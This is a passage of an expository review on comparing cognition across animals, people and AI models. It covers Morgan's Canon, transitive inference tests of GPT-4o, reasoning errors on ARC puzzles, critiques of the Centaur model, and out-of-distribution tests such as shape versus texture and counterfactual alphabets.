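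In all these studies, it is difficult to separate the effects of experience from those of biology, because nobody knows everything a person or a monkey has seen. Researchers can avoid this problem with newborn chicks by raising them in chambers where they control everything the chicks see. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained networks on views from these chambers and compared them with networks trained on natural scenes. If a chick and a network behave differently despite matching visual experience, the difference must come from something else, such as how they learn.

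### Giving animals too much credit, or too little

Comparative psychologists have argued about fair tests for over a century. Their rule of explaining behaviour by lower mental processes where possible is called Morgan's Canon, and an old study of chimpanzees shows why it is useful. The chimpanzees saw a sample picture and, after a short delay, had to choose the matching one from several. They were right more than 90% of the time, as a person who understood the idea of "the same" would be. Further controls showed that they had instead learned 17 separate rules for what to choose in each situation.

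A monkey that seems to compare numbers of dots may similarly be comparing areas, because more dots usually cover more of the screen. If the experimenter shrinks the dots to keep the total area equal, the monkey can instead choose the picture with smaller dots. One team used seven sets of pictures to rule out such alternatives.

The Canon is harder to apply than it sounds. Researchers often accept learning by association, such as a dog's learning that a bell comes before food, as the explanation until someone disproves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* questions this habit. In statistics, the assumption that a treatment has no effect gets priority because the experimenter can estimate how much the results would vary anyway and compare the effect with that. Researchers have no such estimate when choosing between association and reasoning, so they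 need further grounds for preferring one, such as independent evidence that the animal can learn in that way. A claim that a machine is using a shortcut also needs further grounds.

The Canon guards against crediting animals with too much, while Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" warns against doing the same for people. In the macaque data, for example, macaques scored 0.75 against pooled human behaviour on the finest measure, and five other people scored 0.77. Judging the macaques against a perfect 1 would make them seem much less humanlike than they were, because the five people fell well short of 1 too.

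Training and reward can also create false differences between species. An experimenter can tell a person to choose the object in the picture, but a marmoset needs weeks of rewarded practice and may learn something other than the intended task. Kell and colleagues showed each picture to the marmosets for 250 milliseconds and to people for 50, and the marmosets probably lost concentration more often. The researchers therefore compared which pictures were relatively hard for each species, because lapses of attention should lower accuracy on all pictures without much changing their order of difficulty.

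The number of training examples can change which strategy animals of the same species use. In an experiment with pigeons on the same kind of matching task that the chimpanzees did, birds trained with 24 pictures memorised the answers, while birds trained with up to 768 learned a general rule of matching. Comparing only a pigeon trained with 24 pictures with a person could make it seem that pigeons cannot grasp sameness. A network's training set may affect its strategy in the same way, so differences between one trained network and people may partly reflect that network's training set.

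Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, apply these lessons to machines and give as much weight to underestimating them as to overestimating them. In their animal example, an experimenter hides a treat in a container, moves the container out of sight, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the treat, and researchers once concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container distracted the dogs and they followed it instead of the treat. Other tests suggest that dogs do understand that hidden objects still exist.

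Their example from machines is arithmetic with long numbers. A language model receives these numbers in chunks of several digits, and the usual way of cutting them can misalign the chunks of two numbers. For example, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7 when cut in threes from the left, but 1, 234 and 567 when cut from the right. Cutting from the right lines up the thousands of any two numbers and greatly improves some models' arithmetic, which suggests that part of their difficulty came from the format.

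### Transitive inference in animals

Russin and colleagues tested people and networks on transitive inference, such as working out that A is taller than C after learning that A is taller than B and B is taller than C. Psychologists have found this ability, or something like it, in animals from rats to wasps. Because animals cannot read sentences, experimenters use rewards to teach them the order of each pair. With five pictures, A to E, the animal gets a reward for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. It then has to choose between B and D, which it has never seen together.

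A always earned a reward and E never did. B and D are the important pair because each earned one about half the time, so a simple count of rewards cannot separate them. Drake University's *relational learning*, a research group's summary of its work on this test, reports that reinforcement-based models cannot fully explain how animals behave in it.

A learner can nevertheless choose B without doing anything that we would call reasoning. Suppose it gives every picture a score, picks the picture with the higher score, and after each trial raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. If it starts from zero and stops when each winner is 1 ahead of its loser, the scores must be:

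A = 2, B = 1, C = 0, D = −1, E = −2

B is now 2 points ahead of D, although nobody trained that pair. The scores also explain why people, pigeons and macaques are more accurate on pairs that are further apart in the order, because the items' scores differ more. *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* shows that this holds for a class of models that add up a separate contribution from each item. These models reproduce the main patterns in animals' behaviour, while some more powerful neural networks deviate from them and can make mistakes when they generalise.

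### The same test for a language model

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used transitive inference to show what animal research methods can add to tests of language models. They recommend that researchers try to disprove their own explanation, vary the materials, study the kinds of failure, keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about mechanism, and adapt the test to the subject. For claims about behaviour, they borrow the label "functional" from biology. For example, adult meerkats give young pups injured prey to practise on, which biologists call functional teaching because nobody knows whether the adults have any idea what the pups know.

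The researchers then tested GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. In most versions, the prompt listed pairs from a chain of seven items, written with either "bigger than" or ">", and the researchers asked about pairs that were not in the list. Some chains used animals in their true order of size, some reversed that order, and some used random strings of characters.

In the last version, Rane and colleagues copied the animal procedure. They chose seven words with no natural order, showed GPT-4o two neighbouring words at a time and told it whether its choice was correct. After 60 such trials, they tested it on new pairs, where chance accuracy is 50%.

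| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short chain, stated in words | 100% |
| Seven animals in true order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Seven words learned by trial and error | 40% |

GPT-4o's results on the reversed animals show that it relied partly on what it already knew about animals, since the stated premises were enough to answer correctly. More surprisingly, when GPT-4o learned by trial and error, it learned each training pair within three to five trials but performed at chance on new pairs, which even the simple scoring learner above would have got right.

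The Canon's scale of higher and lower processes comes from animals, in which association is widespread and verbal reasoning is not. A language model need not follow that order. GPT-4o could have the higher ability, reasoning from stated premises, and lack the lower one, odd as that sounds. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a model that passes the harder version would pass the easier one.

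Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability for transitive inference. Their results show that its success depends heavily on the format. However, the team gave it only feedback on its choices and never told it that the words had an order. They also did not give the same 60 trials to people, some of whom might have treated the pairs as unrelated facts too. Without that comparison, the test risks the mistake Buckner warns about. GPT-4o is also only one model, and newer ones have replaced it.

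One of their findings conflicts with the experiments of Russin and colleagues, who found that most language models are less accurate on distant pairs when they have to reason from new statements. GPT-4o tended to be more accurate on distant pairs, even with random strings, whose order it could not have known beforehand. It may have used a shortcut. If the prompt listed the pairs in order, larger items came earlier, and the model could have chosen whichever item appeared first. Items far apart in the list would then be easier to tell apart. Shuffling the list would test this, because an item's position would no longer help the model but the logic would stay the same.

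## Errors people and language models make in reasoning

A wrong answer can reveal more about a solver's strategy than a right one, because fewer methods lead to any particular wrong answer than to the right one. This is especially true when the solver has to produce the answer instead of choosing it from a short list. Researchers have compared the mistakes of people and language models on logic problems, ciphers and ARC puzzles, and in classic experiments on learning and choice.

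### Believable conclusions and probable answers

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, although its conclusion is false. "All dogs are animals, some animals are brown, so some dogs are brown" is invalid because its conclusion, though true, doesn't follow from the premises. Psychologists have long known that people tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones.

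Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Show Human-Like Content Effects on Reasoning*, gave language models three kinds of logic problem and varied whether the content agreed with common beliefs. Like people, the models were more accurate when logic and belief pointed to the same answer. The cause could still be different, because a model may favour believable conclusions either because they are common in its training text or because the people who wrote the text had the bias. Eisape and colleagues (2024) found that larger models in Google's PaLM 2 family were more logical than people on such arguments, but still made some of the same errors.

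McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict text should make more mistakes when the right answer is improbable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. One of their tasks was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. Shifting each letter back would work equally well for both.

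The same team later tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It was much more accurate, but it still did better on probable answers and wrote fewer intermediate steps to reach them. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

### Rebuilding the rule behind a wrong answer

Both of those effects are averages over many questions. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to recover the rule behind each mistake. They used ARC, where the solver draws a whole grid, so a wrong answer contains a lot of information.

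Their method starts from a short program that solves the puzzle correctly, written in a language made for ARC with 160 operations, such as finding objects or rotating a grid. Google's language model Gemini receives the puzzle, the correct program and one wrong grid that a solver produced. It then changes a few lines of the program to try to reproduce the wrong grid, and gets 15 tries per grid. A computer runs each changed program and discards it unless its output matches the wrong grid, so poor guesses do little harm. In larger grids, up to two cells may differ.

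In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. In the most frequent wrong answer, a different shape was red. Replacing "least common" with "rightmost" in the program reproduces that answer. The changed rule works for the first two demonstrations and fails only on the third.

The human answers came from an earlier dataset of more than 1,700 people attempting ARC puzzles. LeGris and colleagues removed blank grids, copies of grids in the puzzle, and wrong answers that looked like slips of the mouse. They filtered the answers of two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, in the same way. Each model had answered each of 400 puzzles ten times. They ran GPT-OSS at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes before answering.

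The method reproduced 49% of the 7,402 human errors that remained. On the 400 puzzles that came with hand-written programs, Gemini's proposals reproduced 52% of the human errors, while a brute-force search over every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million in all, reproduced only 26%. The table covers these 400 puzzles.

| Solver | Right answers | Errors reproduced | Extra shortening of the program | Reproduced errors whose rule fits at least one demonstration |
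|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52% | 13.9 points | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51% | 14.7 points | 41% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72.3% | 54% | 15.3 points | 40% |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51.0% | 59% | 21.1 points | 21% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25.0% | 63% | 24.5 points | 16% |

The shortening column measures whether the solver's rule was simpler than the intended one. The programs for human errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct programs, but the method itself favours short programs because changing one line can make others useless, and the software then deletes them. To account for this, the team repeated the procedure with the right grid in place of the wrong one. These programs were only 5.2% shorter, so the errors account for the remaining 13.9 percentage points. In one puzzle, the correct program has to find which of eight rotations and reflections fits the surrounding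 cells. Two common wrong answers used one fixed flip or rotation instead, which made 14 lines of the program unnecessary.

GPT-OSS used simpler rules when it reasoned less. Its weights were the same at every reasoning setting, so the difference cannot come from what it had learned. LeGris and colleagues think that people and models both "satisfice", settling for a rule that seems good enough instead of looking for one that explains everything. When a person's rule fitted only some of the demonstrations, it was more likely to fit the first ones on the screen (41% of such errors) than the last ones (17%), perhaps because people checked the demonstrations in order and stopped early. But puzzle designers may put the simplest demonstration first, which could also explain this pattern.

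The table gives a reason to doubt this explanation. A person who settles for a good-enough rule should have one that fits at least one demonstration, but about three-quarters of the reproduced human errors came with rules that fit none. Some of these people may have found a better rule and made mistakes applying it to the test grid.

### Similar mistakes on different puzzles

The most common mistake was to use the right operation but base it on the wrong feature, such as "rightmost" instead of "least common". It made up 45% of the reproduced human errors and between 43% and 64% of the models' errors. The wrong features are shortcuts, like the copyright mark on the horse pictures.

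However, people and models did not find the same puzzles hard. People's success rates on the puzzles correlated with each model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. These figures may somewhat exaggerate the gap, because only about 11 people tried each puzzle, which makes the human success rates noisy, and because three of the four sets of model answers came from GPT-OSS.

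LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by the operations that the rebuilt programs added or removed. They tested the classifiers on 56 puzzles that people and all the models had sometimes got wrong, using a measure on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 for GPT-OSS at medium and low effort, where the model was less accurate than people. They scored 0.57 to 0.63, not reliably better than guessing, for Qwen and for GPT-OSS at high effort, which were both more accurate than people.

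The more accurate language models made mistakes that were harder to tell from human ones. In image recognition, by contrast, greater accuracy did not reliably make networks more like people. The language-model result needs some caution, because the classifiers used to tell the errors apart had fewer errors from the better models to work with, and a count of operations is a crude description of a rule. The models' errors still included arithmetic steps, such as doubling a number, more often than people's did (10–16%, compared with about 5%), while people more often left out a single step of drawing or colouring (12%, compared with 2–9%). People may have left out steps more often because they had to fill in their grids by hand.

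### How far a program identifies a strategy

Several programs often reproduce the same wrong answer, so the answer alone may not show which mistake the solver made. In one puzzle, for instance, single cells must grow into squares of a new colour. If the centre of a square keeps its old colour, the solver may have coloured only the background cells, or may have forgotten to fill in the middle. To find out how much this matters, LeGris and colleagues planted 148 errors in correct programs and ran their method on the resulting grids. With enough edits allowed, the method found a program that reproduced the grid in 99% of cases, but it found the planted program in only about two-thirds. It identified the right kind of mistake 76% of the time.

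The search also starts from the intended rule and cannot go far from it. Changes replace lines but never add any, so the method will tend to miss rules more complicated than the intended one. Some of the errors in the unexplained half may come from such rules, and the comparison with correct grids does not adjust for this. The tendency towards simple rules is therefore well supported only for the errors that the method reproduced.

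A rule based on something quite different, such as the order of the numbers that stand for colours, would also be hard to reach. This may be one reason why only 7% of Qwen's reproduced errors came with a rule that fitted every demonstration. Beger and colleagues found such rules far more often with o3's wrong answers, but they used different puzzles and relied on the rules the model stated.

Even the right program describes only the rule a solver applied, not how the solver found it. One person might notice the rightmost shape at once, while another considers size, position and frequency before settling on the same rule. LeGris and colleagues suggest also collecting response times, eye movements and think-aloud reports from people, and written reasoning from models. They note that the most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, so studying these models' mistakes will require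 harder puzzles.

### Wrong answers that many people share

Records of people's actions as they solve ARC puzzles show part of their reasoning process. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) logged every action of 260 people who solved up to 75 puzzles each. In the larger of their two experiments, the 220 participants solved 80% of the puzzles they tried within three attempts.

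A wrong answer counted as common if at least five people submitted exactly the same grid on their first attempt. In one puzzle, where the solver had to complete a rotating pattern, 54 people gave the right answer and 71 gave one of three common wrong ones. Someone filling in a grid at random would almost never match another person's mistake, so people who gave the same wrong answer must have had similar ideas about the rule.

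In another puzzle, groups of fewer than three connected cells had to turn green. Most people who made the common mistakes drew their wrong grids as directly as others drew the right one, and a few started over and drew the same wrong grid again. Across all the puzzles, the difficulty was in finding the rule, since people looked longer before their first action on harder puzzles (a correlation of 0.69) but didn't take more unnecessary steps while drawing (−0.01).

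When people give the same wrong answer, they may share a bias, or the demonstrations may allow more than one rule. The reconstructed programs help to distinguish these explanations. Ahn and colleagues took their puzzles from the 400 in the table above. Of the human errors that LeGris and colleagues reproduced on those 400 puzzles, less than 2% came with a rule that fitted every demonstration. Ambiguous puzzles therefore seem to explain few of the mistakes, at least among those the method could reproduce. Ahn and colleagues tested only people, so their data cannot show whether the biases are specific to people.

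### Learning a rule and its exceptions

People and language models come to ARC with very different experience. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave people and networks much simpler than language models the same practice on a new task. They asked 207 people to sort drawings of eight bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in wings, antennae and body pattern, each of which had two versions. Sorting by one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. Each person had 240 trials with feedback, and a small network with 32 hidden units learned from the same trials in the same order.

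Accuracy on the exceptions distinguishes guessing, which gets half of them right, from applying the simple rule, which gets them all wrong. When exceptions and ordinary bugs were mixed throughout, people got 44% of the exceptions right in the first 48 trials, significantly below chance. The average network's accuracy on exceptions also fell to a low of 44%.

The researchers then worked out which of several strategies best fitted each person's or network's answers, allowing for occasional lapses. The table shows the shares of people and networks that followed each of the two main strategies in a final test.

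| Order of practice | Rule with exceptions: people | Rule with exceptions: networks | Rule only: people | Rule only: networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions became more frequent | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Same mixture throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Exceptions became less frequent | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

People's response times support the classification. When the mixture stayed the same throughout, they initially took no longer to respond to exceptions than to ordinary bugs, as we would expect if they were applying one rule to everything. From the third of the five blocks onwards, they took about 8–11% longer to respond to exceptions.

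The networks resembled people partly because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and lapse rate to match people's accuracy under all three orders, on ordinary bugs and exceptions separately. The table compares groups, so it does not show that a particular person and her network used the same strategy. Gradually adding exceptions improved people's accuracy on ordinary bugs but slightly lowered the networks'.

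A second experiment is more convincing because the team kept the networks' settings and refitted only the lapse rates. Before the main task, the learners practised with other bugs that required either one feature or a combination of two. The researchers expected learners who had practised with one feature to ignore the others, and so to benefit more from a gradual introduction of exceptions. This happened in the networks and in 1,027 new participants. After practice with one feature, the gradual order raised the share of people using the rule with its exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8%. After practice with two features, the share rose from 51.4% to 73.4%. A shared response to a change in training is better evidence of similar learning than a shared level of accuracy, although many kinds of learner might respond this way.

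### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is a language model trained to predict what people will do in psychology experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Meta's language model Llama on written records of 160 experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique, the records contained over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each record describes the task and then lists the trials in order, with the person's choices marked.

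A model like this gets a score of −ln *p* for each choice, where *p* is the probability it gave to what the person chose. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than models psychologists had designed for each task did, and it also did well on some tasks outside its training set. The preprint's title called it "a foundation model of human cognition", but the version published in *Nature* in 2025 had the more modest title "A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition".

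Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the task description. They took the four tasks on which it predicted people best and either deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with new ones to output the letter J whenever a certain marker appeared. The marker came before every choice, so a model that followed the new instructions would always answer J and predict people badly.

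Centaur did not follow the misleading instruction. With that instruction or with none, it still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks. When it saw only the earlier choices, it outperformed those models on two of the tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices.

The result with choices alone is the most damaging. A model can beat a psychological model without being told what the task is, so beating one is poor evidence that Centaur has captured how people do the task. The test with the letter J is harder to interpret. After the instruction to press J, the text still recorded a person pressing other keys, so a good prediction would be that she continues to do so. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026)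 argues that Centaur has the same task in every experiment, which is to finish a story about somebody else. If so, Centaur did not fail by ignoring the instruction, but its success on 160 experiments is also not evidence that it has 160 human abilities.

Centaur predicted people's choices better with the original text than with any of the altered versions. This suggests that it uses some of the text's meaning, but the altered versions were also unlike its training data, which could have lowered its scores. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) proposes a finer test, in which an experimenter changes only the instructions, what the person saw, the feedback or the earlier choices, and leaves the other three alone. This would distinguish a model that needs only the earlier choices from one that also uses the text's regular layout to find them but doesn't use the meaning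 of the rest.

Another way to test Centaur is to have it do a task itself. When it predicts a person's next choice, it can use her earlier choices, which already reflect her strategy. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not trained on, people sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a model built for the task. When it sorted the cards itself, it was less accurate than people and far more often kept following the old rule after it changed. Critics quoted by O'Grady (2025) also complained that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and had superhuman reaction times.

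Centaur's results on the two-step task are better. In this task, a person chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and either place may hold a reward. If a reward follows one of the unusual moves, someone who repeats whatever was rewarded will choose the same option again, while someone who thinks about where the options usually lead will switch. People differ in how much they use each strategy, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports a similar spread across Centaur's runs when it performed the task itself. The paper also notes that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out where the first choice will lead, so it may produce the human pattern by other means.

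### Fair tests and human standards

A model's mistakes can also come from the way the experimenter asks. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study by Hu and Frank (2024) of whether language models know that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. An experimenter can ask a model which sentence is better English, or measure which one it assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank often got better results with the second method. Answering the question requires an explicit judgment about grammar, but a speaker can use the right verb without making one.

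A comparison can also be unfair when only one side has had practice. In an earlier experiment, people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses, but their apparent advantage came from preparation. Lampinen (2023) noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

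Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always reveals a missing ability. They say a model can also fail because of the demands of the question or limits on how much computation it can do before it answers. In their example, someone puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. An experimental model that could repeat its internal processing first answered that the jars were too big, but with more repetitions it settled on the glow sticks. Similarly, GPT-OSS's accuracy on ARC rose from 25% to 72% with more reasoning, so a researcher who had tested it only at low effort would have badly underestimated it.

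Millière and Rathkopf, however, accept an obstacle as an excuse only if the cause of the failure lies in parts of the system that do not produce its successes. Checking this usually means looking inside the model, unless the experimenter can remove the obstacle and repeat the test, as Firestone recommends and Lampinen did.

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to assume that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. They argue that competence depends on whether the method is general. A table of memorised sums would not count as competence at addition because it fails on new numbers, whereas an unfamiliar algorithm that works for all numbers would. They accept human thought as a starting point for deciding what to look for, but not as a condition that every competent system has to meet. This addresses the possible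 objection that human thought is the only standard available, since people are the only undisputed example of reasoning with language.

ARC shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an error. When a solver's rule fits every demonstration but gives a different answer from the official one, LeGris and colleagues describe the rule as arguably just as valid. The answer is still marked wrong because the designer had another rule in mind, which most people would probably see. This scoring is reasonable for testing whether a model generalises as people do, but it is much less clear that the answer is an error if the aim is to test whether the model can reason.

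## Tests on cases unlike the training data

So far, the evidence about errors has come from cases somebody chose to test. An engineer who wants to install a network in a hospital also needs to know how it will do on cases nobody has tried.

### What a clean record can promise

Suppose a network labels 300 randomly chosen scans without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. So, with 95% confidence, the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, *n* random trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/*n* at the same confidence level, so a bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials.

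This bound holds only for scans from the same distribution as the 300. If the engineer moves the network to a new hospital where no kind of scan is more than *w* times as frequent as before, the bound becomes *w* times as large, because all the failures could be among the scans that have become *w* times as frequent.

For example, the network might fail on every scan that shows a pacemaker. If 0.5% of scans at the first hospital show one, there is a 22% chance that none of the 300 will. At a heart clinic where 20% of scans show a pacemaker, such scans are 40 times as frequent, so the bound is about 40%. The network actually fails on 20% of the clinic's scans.

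If no patient at the first hospital had a pacemaker, no value of *w* is large enough, so the 300 trials give no bound. To predict anything about such scans, the engineer has to assume something about the network's strategy. Column addition shows how much knowing the strategy can help. Each step adds two digits and sometimes a carried 1, so there are only 200 different steps. A calculator that gets all 200 right, and uses them in the same way in every column, will correctly add numbers of any length. But no list of correct answers can prove that it uses the same steps on numbers longer than those tested.

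An experimenter who cannot test everything can at least choose cases on which the likely strategies give different answers.

### Shape against texture

Heat maps cannot show whether a network recognises a cat by its outline or by its fur. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with pictures that gave one object the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They measured shape bias:

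shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

When a picture combines the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. Shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among all answers of these two kinds. It was 96% for people and 22% for the neural network ResNet-50. The pictures were unusual for both, since people had hardly ever seen such objects either.

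The preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. The team repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the new pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

Some later models are much closer to people on this test. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, and *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports 99% for Imagen. Yet on distorted images, Imagen's errors agree less with people's errors than different people's errors agree with each other, so a model can prefer shape as strongly as people do and still fail on different images.

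In models that also accept text, the preference for shape or texture depends partly on the question. Gavrikov and colleagues (2024), in *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?*, varied one model's shape bias from 49% to 72% by changing only the prompt.

The formula also leaves out answers that match neither object. A network that answers "cat" 10 times, "elephant" 10 times and something else 80 times has a shape bias of 50%, the same as one that splits all 100 answers evenly between the two. Conflict pictures test only shape against texture, although a network may rely on something else. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues (2025) instead weakened shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much accuracy fell. They found that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of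 outline, and less on texture than the 2018 result suggested. The original experiment is still good evidence that these networks did not use an object's overall shape as people do, but weaker evidence of what they used instead.

### Pictures on which models disagree

The experimenter who made the cat with an elephant's skin had to think of shape and texture first. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) generated test pictures without naming the features in advance. They took two networks and adjusted an image's pixels until one network was confident that it showed, say, a 7 and the other was confident that it showed a 3. Then they asked people what they saw, knowing that each person could fully agree with at most one network.

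Controversial stimuli extend an older method, adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people notice no difference but a network's answer changes. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, take the resulting collapse in accuracy as a reason to doubt that networks recognise objects as people do. Experimenters using adversarial examples have to assume that the right answer stays the same, whereas with controversial stimuli they use people's judgments to decide which network did better.

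Golan and colleagues showed people handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, and asked them to rate how likely it was that each category was present. The networks gave similar answers on ordinary pictures, so those pictures did little to show which one best matched people. On the controversial pictures, on which the networks disagreed, the best model of people's judgments of digits reconstructs the image as each possible digit and chooses the one that fits best. The best model for photographs had learned both what images look like and which labels go with them. Networks that had learned only to assign labels did worse.

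None of the models fully explained the human judgments. The method ranks only the candidates it is given, so the best of them could still work quite differently from people. The synthetic pictures also look strange, and a network that fails to match people's judgments on them might match those judgments well on photographs. In *Testing the Limits of Natural Language Models for Predicting Human Language Judgements* (2023), Golan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also choosing pairs of sentences from ordinary text where two language models disagreed about which sentence was more probable. GPT-2 matched people best out of nine models, but it also made clear mistakes.

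### Invented alphabets

A language model may do well on a puzzle because its training data contained many like it. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including some between strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, then pqrs should change to pqrt.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell changed the alphabet. Suppose the puzzle states that *d* and *m* have swapped places, so the alphabet begins:

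a b c m e f g h i j k l d n

Lewis and Mitchell tested people and GPT models on letter puzzles that used a reordered alphabet. For example, if d and m swap places and abc changes to abm, then jkl should change to jkd. A solver that uses the familiar alphabet will answer jkm. In other puzzles, they replaced the letters with symbols such as "%" and "&". People solved the new puzzles about as well as puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, but the GPT models did substantially worse, as Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

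Webb, Holyoak and Lu disputed that this was a failure of analogy. *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* argues that an unfamiliar alphabet requires the solver to count positions in a list, which language models do poorly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When GPT-4 could write and run programs, it solved the puzzles about as well as people.

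This is a fair use of Firestone's advice to remove the obstacle and repeat the test. However, Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the next letter in the new alphabet, so difficulty with counting may not explain all the failures. A program also treats every alphabet the same way, so GPT-4's success with code shows that it could work out what the puzzle required, but not that it uses a general method when it answers without code.

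In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like People Can?* (2024), Stevenson and colleagues gave children, adults and language models analogy problems that used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. The children and adults easily applied the same method to unfamiliar characters, but the language models did not.

Newer models have replaced all of these. The closest result for a recent model comes from Beger and colleagues, who replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols. GPT-5.2 became less accurate but still solved most of the puzzles.

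### Animal-AI and ability profiles

The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated arena in which a program controls a small moving body and looks for food. Many of its tasks come from experiments on animals, such as going around a barrier to reach food or remembering where food disappeared. In a 2019 competition, the organisers kept the test tasks secret, so entrants had to train their programs on arenas they designed themselves.

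In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 of these programs with 52 children aged 6 to 10. The two groups performed similarly on simple navigation. The children were much better at tasks that involved detours or hidden food, and both groups did badly when they had to use a tool. A single average over all the tasks would have hidden this pattern.

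It would also be a poor guide to any particular task. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose recording a solver's success at each level of difficulty. Two solvers might have these success rates:

| Solver | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
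| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both average 50%. But if a new task is at level 1, we can be confident that A will solve it, while for B we can only guess. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define capability as the area under the curve of success against difficulty:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

Here ψ(*h*) is the success rate at difficulty *h*. If each level is one unit wide, A and B both have a capability of 2. Generality, a separate measure, is highest when a solver succeeds at every task up to some level and none beyond it, as A does. B might have learned a trick that works for half the tasks at each level, which would make its successes hard to predict without knowing the trick.

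People are more general solvers than programs on some tests but not on others. On 25 letter-series problems, one person was more general than a computer program but less capable. On another test, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

The measure's accuracy depends on how well the scale captures difficulty. Researchers can base the scale on features of the task, such as the number of objects or the amount of noise, or on how many other solvers succeed. The second approach can go wrong when solvers use different strategies. In LeGris and colleagues' study, the ARC puzzles that were hard for people were often not the ones that were hard for language models, so a scale based on people's results would have predicted the models' failures poorly.

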